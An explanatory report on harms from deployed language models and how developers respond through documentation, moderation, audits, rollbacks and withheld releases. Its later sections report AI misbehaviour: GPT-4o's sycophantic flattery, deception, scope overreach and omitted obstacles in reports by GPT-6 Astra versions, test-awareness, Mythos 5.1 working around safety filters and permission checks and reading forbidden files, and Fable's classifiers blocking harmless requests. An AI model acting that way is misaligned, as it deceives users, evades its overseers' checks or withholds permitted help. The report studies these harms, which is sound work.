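# Documentation, content moderation and external audits as responses to harms from deployed language models

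## Harms from language models in use and how developers respond

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The model stores these patterns in billions of numbers called weights. Companies set the weights by training the model on general text, then adjust them with examples and ratings of good answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on models trained this way. So many people use these systems that even rare faults matter. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would occur hundreds of times a week.

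People reach a model by three main routes, and who can change it depends on the route. With a chat product such as ChatGPT, one company trains the model, runs it on its own computers and designs the app. It can retrain the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, add filters or withdraw the service, and every user gets the change at once. Other businesses rent access through a programming interface, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. A bank that builds a helpdesk this way can write its own instructions and add its own filters, but it has little or no control over the model's weights. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier can change the system without telling the businesses that depend on it. Some companies also publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware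 can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and controls its versions. The deployer is the organisation that offers a product built on the model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while the bank in the example is only a deployer. When something goes wrong, the deployer may receive the complaint, but only the developer can retrain the model.

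### How a harm comes to be documented

A harm counts as documented once a public source, such as a study, news report, court filing or incident database, links a model's output to damage suffered by people or organisations. The link need not be proven, and many entries rest on allegations.

Language models in use have been linked to a range of harms. ChatGPT generated a false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case, in which the digital rights group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes two more cases. The streaming site Twitch temporarily banned "Nothing, Forever", an AI-generated sitcom, over transphobic and homophobic dialogue, and a helpline chatbot gave dieting advice to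 people with eating disorders. The gravest allegations concern suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old have sued OpenAI over his death.

Cases like these become public through several channels. Academic researchers ask a model questions with known answers and count the errors. One such test, cited by Popchanovska and colleagues, found that general-purpose models invented material in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US federal court cases. These tests measure how often models make errors, but they may not involve anyone who was harmed. Court rulings document real consequences, though not how often they occur. In one case, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Journalists uncover other failures, and users report many more, either on social media or to the company, where the reports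 usually stay private.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI incidents, which it defines as any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records helped the industry avoid repeating accidents. The database covers all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars and faked videos. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors review it. Entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries between May and July of that year. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, instead uses software to sort news stories. By early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and "hazards", meaning events that could have led to harm. Researchers also build smaller collections for particular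 purposes, such as RealHarm, a dataset of published chatbot failures.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an AI incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise AI as its cause. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it, and the report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Some harms are lost at each stage, and the losses compound. A shocking chatbot answer to an articulate American user is easily recorded, while a slow disadvantage spread across a poor district in a country where few people speak English probably never is. Most reports also come from a small group of people. When the researchers looked, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions.

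A rising count is therefore hard to interpret, because it may reflect more harm, more use or more press attention. As a test case, Mengesha and colleagues took conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, while they estimate that the actual number of such conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. But the number of conversations in which users sought that support roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell by a little under half. The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's own published percentages, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbot, and they give it only medium confidence. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap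 between twelve entries and several million conversations.

### What the records miss

News-based incident collections favour sudden, visible events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency, subtle persuasion and long-running emotional trouble rarely produce a single event to report. All of its cases came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account. Developers' internal records would fill some of the gap, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse them while they stay inside the company.

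Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to fill this gap by studying unsolicited online posts. The researchers, who work at Google, itself a developer, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described a harm or worry connected with AI. The model then grouped these posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list of risks.

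The researchers compared their categories with the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used expert list. They judged that their categories fully covered 13 types, partly covered eight and missed three. The missed types were abstract matters, such as the concentration of power, which people seldom post about from personal experience. Reddit users also described problems that the expert list lacked or lumped together. For example, they raised four separate privacy complaints: leaks of personal details, leaks of business secrets, the use of people's data for training without consent, and surveillance.

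The most unexpected subcategory was grief over the loss of an AI companion, with about 8,500 posts. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The distress arose because the developer could change a chat product for everyone at once. None of the expert lists that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had an equivalent category.

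The figure of 575,000 is not a count of injuries. The researchers checked a sample of the posts that the model had marked as harms and found that about 30% were not. About 45% of the posts were labelled as user frustration, often for routine complaints about a product, and the study deliberately counted feared harms as well as actual ones. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general public. Rowe and colleagues call their method a scouting tool, which seems right because it can show that a kind of harm exists and roughly when complaints about it surge, but not how common it is.

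### Three kinds of response

Once a harm is public, the developer usually responds with documentation, content moderation, an external audit, or some combination of these. Documentation includes model cards, which are short, structured documents on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and system cards, which are longer and also cover safety tests and safeguards. Developers hope that deployers and users who know the limits will stay within them. Content moderation uses rules and tools to block, alter or act on what users ask and what the model answers. In an external audit, people independent of the developer examine the model or the company against a stated standard or claim, but the model changes only if someone acts on their findings.

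Developers adopt some of these measures by choice and others because a regulator or court requires them. An early order came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed users' conversations and payment information. The authority gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, but maintained that it had always complied with European data protection law.

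Courts tend to deal with harms one case at a time. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot, not the company, was legally responsible for what it told customers, but the tribunal did not accept this, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. The tribunal left it to the airline to correct the chatbot, and the airline said it would update it.

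Voluntary and forced changes can be hard to tell apart, since a company may act before anyone orders it to because it expects an order. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot, and other companies made changes, after pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

### How often a public response follows

*From Incidents to Insights* is the most detailed study of what happens after an AI incident is recorded. Richards and colleagues at the University of Cambridge downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports. They sorted every incident by who had built the system, who had deployed it and who had been harmed. They then examined the incidents with a "response", which the database's editors define as an official public statement by an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system.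 Since 2023, the editors have tagged reports that contain one. They hoped that companies would explain what had failed, as software firms do after a security breach.

Only 48 of the 962 incidents, or 5%, had any tagged response, spread over 163 reports. Even that overstates how often companies responded. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents and found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the editors' own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of people outside the company. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, for example, the 21 tagged reports covered parents, the school, police and legislators. Others contained a statement the company gave when a journalist or regulator pressed it, and these statements often blamed somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles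 by invented AI authors, blamed the outside firm that had supplied the articles.

Five of the 163 reports were official statements that the responsible party had volunteered. Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its release in 2016. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including some of racially diverse Nazis, and said it was working on a fix. In each case the company could hardly have denied the problem. The companies promised to learn and improve, but their statements did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

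The researchers also compared which kinds of incident received a response. Incidents where a single known company both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response, a smaller share than one might expect. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly faked images, audio and video, made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues suggest that the public acted because there was no one to hold responsible. They may be right, but an unidentified developer cannot issue a statement, so the 29% measures public reaction, not how willing companies are to respond.

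Where harm came from language models that other businesses had built into their own products, the study found no response from the large technology companies behind the models. It did find some responses where the same company had built and deployed the chatbot. The researchers think that selling access through third parties may have reduced the pressure on developers. They also note that Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when an organisation was harmed. This contrast rests on one pair of cases, and the researchers call the evidence tentative.

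The researchers stress that none of these percentages describes AI harms in general. The press favors surprising and controversial stories, only a small fraction of press reports reaches the database, and nearly all of those are in English. Harms that nobody has yet put into words are probably missing. The number of reports per incident also depends on how long a few volunteers keep adding them. One volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out. The database covers all AI, so its entries include 41 Tesla crashes, which have no bearing on chatbots.

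The answer also depends on what counts as a response. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to search one news article for each of 1,200 entries in the same database, looking for reported actions, and found at least one in 1,136 (95%). They counted actions by anyone, including courts, police and regulators, and also counted apologies and announced plans. Allmendinger and colleagues applied a much narrower test, matching 1,901 incidents of all kinds with the filings that listed companies must make to the US securities regulator. The company had reported the incident itself in 33 cases (under 2%), though the sample excludes firms that were privately held, including OpenAI.

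Almost every recorded incident draws some public reaction, but developers rarely give their own account of what went wrong. All three counts leave out private repairs, since a developer can retrain a model or tighten a filter without announcing it. The 95% figure also does not show that anything was repaired, because Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies had carried out the steps they announced or whether those steps had reduced the harm.

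## What it means for a response to address the underlying problem

A company can carry out a response and see complaints fall without fixing the underlying problem. That problem is the feature of the model, product or business that causes the harm and would keep causing it even if someone suppressed the visible symptom. Examples include a false association that a model learned in training, a companion app's failure to check its users' ages, and a company's habit of releasing updates because users like them, regardless of what expert testers think.

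### Four questions to ask of a response

1. Did the company carry it out? An announcement does not settle this, so someone has to check the product itself or the company's records.
2. Does it work as the company describes? A tester can feed a filter several hundred harmful messages and count how many it stops.
3. Did the harm become rarer? The answer requires a count from before and after, set against the amount of use in each period.
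4. Is the cause still present? To find out, a tester has to get around the measure, for example by switching it off, rewording the request or trying another product built on the same model.

A measure can succeed in every other respect and still leave the cause of a harm in place. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a rented model that tends to treat weights in pounds as kilograms. A parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram the right answer is 300 milligrams, but the chatbot answers 660. After a newspaper reports several overdoses, the chain adds a filter that replaces any answer containing a children's dose with advice to ring a pharmacist.

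The chain switches the filter on, and it catches 990 of 1,000 test questions about children's doses. Over the next year, overdoses linked to the chatbot fall from 40 to one, though as many people use it as before. But the model still confuses the units, so it gives a frail woman who weighs 90 pounds the dose for someone who weighs 90 kilograms. A vet's app that uses the same model has no filter, and its users overdose their dogs. The developer could correct the model, but may never hear about the confusion if the chain considers the matter closed.

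### The argument that suppressing a symptom leaves the cause in place

The general argument behind the example runs as follows:

1. A harmful answer comes from some feature of the model, product or business.
2. That feature can usually produce harm in more than one way: in different words, on a different subject or through a different product.
3. The response acts on the answers people complained about, and on close relatives of those answers, but leaves the feature alone.
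4. The feature therefore goes on producing harm wherever the response does not reach.
5. The company and the public judge the response by the original complaints, which have largely stopped.
6. The remaining harm is therefore harder to notice, and the company is under less pressure to remove the cause.

If a feature can cause harm in only one way and a filter blocks it completely, the harm ends even though the cause remains. The argument also assumes that people stop looking once the complaints stop, but a careful company might keep looking. Showing that a particular measure is superficial therefore requires testing the system in cases the measure was not designed to cover.

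Two older studies of bias are still useful because each measured the symptom and the cause separately. One examined a technology that came before today's language models, and the other examined models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

### Gender bias in "debiased" word representations

In the 2010s many language programs relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Embeddings also pick up stereotypes from the text they are built from. When researchers used one built from Google News articles to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the result was "homemaker".

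In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this bias and remove it. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a "gender direction". The bias of a word *w* is its projection on that direction, *w* · (*he* − *she*), with all vectors scaled to length one. The word leans male if this number is large and positive, and female if it is large and negative. To remove the bias, they set the projection to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". In 2018 a team led by Jieyu Zhao trained new embeddings in a way that pushed most of the gender information into the last number of each vector, which users could then drop. Both methods worked well when judged by the projection.

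*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that a word's projection onto the gender direction was only one sign of the bias. After debiasing, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Two words can stay close after debiasing because it removes only the gender part of their similarity. The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* of length one is *u* · *v*. If *g* is the gender direction, also scaled to length one, this similarity is the sum of a gender part, (*u* · *g*)(*v* · *g*), and a part from all the other directions. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a projection of 0.3 on *g*. Debiasing removes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and leaves 0.51. Scaling the shortened vectors back to length one raises the similarity to 0.56, so the two words are still neighbours.

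Gonen and Goldberg then measured how much of the bias they could recover. In one test, they used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups without gender labels, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict which way 4,000 others had originally leaned. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both tests.

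| Test | 2016 method: before | 2016 method: after | 2018 method: ordinary embedding | 2018 method: debiased embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Guessing the lean of 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Most of the information was still there. The 2018 method left less of it than the 2016 method in the sorting test but more in the guessing test, so which method worked better depends on the test. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". In their view, the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it, so the designers had corrected the measurement and left most of the association in place.

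Gonen and Goldberg's finding is good evidence that the cause of a problem can remain after a fix, but it is weak evidence about harm. They worried that a program for screening CVs could pick up the remaining pattern and favour men, but they did not build or test one.

### Dialect prejudice after training on human feedback

In training on human feedback, developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined whether this training reduces a model's racial prejudice or only its open expression.

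Hofmann and colleagues adapted a technique from studies in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models tweets in either African American English or Standardized American English. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in African American English and "feel too real" in Standardized American English. The models had to continue a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". These prompts never mentioned race. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations, so that only the dialect differed. Another contained 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is less controlled but closer to real life, where topic and dialect are related. The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and separately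 prompted them about African Americans by name.

When the question named African Americans, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

To isolate the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when African Americans were named explicitly. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between open and hidden attitudes more than doubled, from about 0.9 to 2.1 points, almost entirely because the open attitudes improved. Larger models also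 showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of the standard dialect. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The researchers admit that the tasks are artificial, and no court decides cases this way, but employers do use AI to screen applicants.

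GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are only one pair of models, and they may have differed in more than human feedback, but the explanation from Hofmann and colleagues is plausible. Text from the web contains both open racism and subtler material, such as mocking imitations of the dialect. Data filters and human raters remove the open racism because people recognise it, but nobody was screening for the subtler material. The researchers warn that developers, who usually tested only for open prejudice, might take its decline as a sign that they had solved the problem. This is the last step of the argument above, in which reducing the symptom draws attention away from the cause.

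Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) gave models pairs of tweets with the same intent in the two dialects. The models still showed hidden bias, which was stronger when a model saw both tweets together than when it judged each one separately. Naming the dialects increased the bias, whereas naming the racial group had led GPT-4 to produce flattering adjectives.

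Kondapally and colleagues also tried a remedy closer to the cause. They retrained models for "counterfactual fairness", the principle that a judgement should stay the same when only the dialect changes. This narrowed the average gap for some traits when the models judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when they compared tweets side by side. The second result matters in practice because choosing between job applicants involves comparing them.

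*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces the bias to several stages of development. Texts in African American English make up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. This is partly because the filters developers use to clean their data remove these texts disproportionately, so filtering may contribute to the bias. Reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, are on average about 4% less accurate on such texts and often give them lower scores.

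### The reply: no single cause, and fewer people harmed

The dialect research also supports the main objection to the symptom-and-cause argument, that some harms have no single cause to remove. If the bias comes from the web, the filters and the reward models together, correcting one will leave the others. A developer also cannot simply delete the prejudice from a model, because the same billions of weights produce all of its answers, good and bad.

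The second part of the objection is that a response can reduce harm without removing its cause, as seat belts reduce injuries without preventing crashes. If a fault harms 800 people a week and a filter stops nine cases in ten, the filter spares 720 people a week, even if the fault remains in the model's weights. Taking the problem seriously should include using the filter before anyone finds a fix for the fault itself.

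What counts as the cause is also partly a matter of choice. In the pharmacy example, it could be the model's confusion over units, which the filter doesn't fix. It could equally be the chain's decision to let an untested chatbot give out children's doses, and the filter does stop the chatbot from doing that. A claim that a response "addressed the underlying problem" therefore means little unless it specifies the problem.

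The objection is a good reason to adopt partial measures, but not to treat them as cures. Leaving the underlying cause in place matters most where people can easily avoid the measure, as when they download a model's weights and remove its safeguards, or when a second business rents the same model and adds no filter. It matters less when a single company controls the only product and keeps checking it.

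### Changing or withdrawing the product

A company that runs its own service can also return to an earlier version, close the product to some users or decide not to release a model. These responses do not necessarily address the cause of a harm more directly than a filter does, even though they look more drastic.

**OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o.** On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model seeks human approval, typically by flattering or agreeing with people. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and they changed the model's hidden instructions that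 night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The new instructions treated the symptom, while the rollback removed the update that had made it worse. But OpenAI could not identify a single faulty part of the update, which combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

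The way OpenAI decided to launch the update was also a cause. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

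OpenAI rolled back the update within days, which very likely helped, though the company gave no figures for flattery before and after. The rollback did not remove every cause of the problem. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the restored version was probably still somewhat sycophantic, and users still liked being agreed with. The promised changes to the launch process come closest to addressing the cause, if the company keeps to them.

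Character.AI is a service on which people create AI characters and talk to them. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force from that date, which confirms the rule but doesn't show how many teenagers get past it.

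Child safety advocates praised the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages and whether the ban would reduce the wider harms of chatbots. Both reactions make sense because they assume different underlying problems. If the problem was that the company offered companion chat to children, the restriction removes it as far as the age checks work. But an age limit doesn't change how the characters behave with a vulnerable person, so if that was the problem, adults and any teenagers who pass as adults are still exposed to it.

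Withdrawing a product can also do harm. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that young people cut off too quickly from an AI companion might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. The grief on Reddit when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o makes this prediction more plausible.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the other cases because the company acted before the public had the model. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*,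 adds that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorised scope and honestly reporting what it had done.

Withholding this model protected the public from it about as well as any measure could. Whether OpenAI dealt with the cause has to be judged by the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. According to its system card, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a problem that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". So at least part of the problem with honest reporting remained in a model that OpenAI released. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more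 signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores may therefore hide a decline.

OpenAI has also tried to address causes. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported changes to training that ranged from the mix of data to how answers were graded, and found the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 then did worse in this respect, which suggests that a gain made in training one version may not carry over to the next. On the day it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The guidelines include a section on investigating incidents in which a model misbehaves. Such an investigation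 could find a cause that a decision about release would not address.

### How researchers test a response

Most of the evidence on documentation, moderation and audits comes from a few study designs:

- Researchers compare the risks that developers list in their documents with the harms in incident databases, as in the AI Model Risk Catalog.
- They replay real chatbot failures through a filter and count how many it flags, which is how the RealHarm dataset has served.
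- They re-audit a product with the original method to see which faults have gone, as the 2019 study *Actionable Auditing* did.
- They compare audited companies with unaudited ones over the same period, to separate the effect of the audit from improvements that would have happened anyway.

A filter could flag every replayed failure while the model behind it kept producing more, so replaying failures can show only that the filter works. A re-audit comes closer to testing whether the underlying problem has been fixed, provided the company has not simply tuned its product to the original test. Auditors can guard against this by adding new test cases to the old ones. Gonen and Goldberg did something similar when they looked at a word's neighbours after others had corrected its distance from "he" and "she".

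## Model documentation and how it is meant to reduce harm

Documenting a model reduces harm only if it leads someone to act differently. For example, a deployer might choose another model after reading the documentation, or the developer might find and fix a fault while writing it. The four main kinds of document differ in what they describe and who is supposed to read them.

| Document | What it describes | Main intended readers |
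|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A collection of speech or writing, and the people who produced and labelled it | Researchers and developers who work with language |
| Datasheet | A dataset of any kind | People who create datasets, and people who train or test models on them |
| Model card | One trained model | Businesses and programmers choosing a model, regulators, people whom the model affects |
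| System card | A released AI system, including its safeguards | Safety researchers, regulators, business customers |

### Documents about data

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) aims to address the problem of developers training language software on text from some groups of people and then using it on others. A data statement explains why the collectors chose the texts, which language and dialect they are in, who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them, and in what setting. Papers that reuse the dataset include a summary of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman estimated that the full version would take two to three hours to write, once the author had the information.

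Bender and Friedman illustrate the use of data statements with an invented case. An American hospital builds a program that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. In Abuja the program misses local trends and leads doctors to order unnecessary tests. The fault is in another supplier's component, which selects the tweets that are in English. Its makers trained it only on carefully edited American and British text, so it discards most tweets from Abuja as "not English". Bender and Friedman argue that if the component had come with a data statement, the hospital's IT staff could have noticed the mismatch and asked for a replacement before any patient was affected.

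*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets the way electronics manufacturers document even the simplest component, with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset, so developers could easily use one for a purpose it did not suit. A datasheet answers questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question is whether the people in the data consented to its use. When the researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. The format has lasted, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends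 that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

### The model card, section by section

Even a perfect datasheet cannot show how well a model trained on the data will work. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards to fill this gap. At the time, the public tended to discover faults, such as face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, only after companies had deployed a model. Buyers had little information about what a model was suitable for or whom it worked badly for.

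The researchers recommended one or two pages in nine sections. One of their sample cards covers a classifier that estimates how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. In order, the sections are:

1. Model details: the developer, date, version and type of model. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed this one in 2017.
2. Intended use: what the model is for, and what it is not for. Jigsaw meant the classifier to help human moderators, not to replace them or to judge individuals.
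3. Factors: the groups, equipment or conditions that may affect performance. Here they are words for groups that people often attack, such as "gay".
4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them. This card uses "pinned AUC", which measures how well the scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones for each group, whatever cut-off a moderator sets.
5. Evaluation data: the test set. Researchers generated the test comments by putting different identity words into the same sentences.
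6. Training data: comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with labels from crowdworkers. The data is proprietary, so the card gives only an outline.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results for each group and, ideally, for combinations of groups. Version 1 did badly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and version 5 did better.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them. For privacy reasons, the classifier ignores a commenter's history.
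9. Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know. The artificial test comments cover only a small part of what people write.

Combinations of groups matter because separate results for each group can hide a fault. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired both women and Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers.

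### A vague limitation and a usable one

Suppose a landlord wants a language model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. The model card contains this warning:

> The model may produce biased text.

The landlord can do nothing with this, because it is true of every language model. A usable version would look like the following, in which all the numbers are invented:

> When sorting repair requests, the model marks 18% of urgent messages as routine if the writer's first language is not English (90 of 500), and 6% if it is (30 of 500). The test set was 1,000 urgent messages, all in English, that two city landlords received in 2025. Housing officers judged which messages were urgent.

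The landlord now knows the group, the task, the error rate and the test set. If it gets 200 urgent requests a month from tenants whose first language is not English, it can expect the model to mark about 36 of them as routine, compared with 12 at the lower rate. Given the sample size, the true rate for this group is probably between 15% and 21%. The landlord could have staff read everything the model marks as routine. It could also try the model on its own old messages, which would be wise if its tenants write differently from those in the test.

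The warning should also include how often the model marks routine requests as urgent. The landlord needs this figure because a model that marked every message as urgent would never miss an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error because different people care about different errors. For example, the operator of a surveillance camera worries about missing a suspect, while the people it films worry about a false match.

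### What a system card adds

A chatbot consists of a model, hidden instructions, filters and other software. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out that these parts can behave differently once a company combines them. This is the reason to document the whole system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example of model documentation. It is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the models' successors in November. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a card that described only the weights would omit how they differ. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser limits and is open only to vetted people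 and organisations.

Much of the document reports safety tests, and some of the results are unflattering. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models. It was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored inside the company, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access.

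In the card, Anthropic also acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless requests. They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The card reports that hidden safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests on the company's own website, but a business that rents the model and writes its own instructions can't assume the same improvement.

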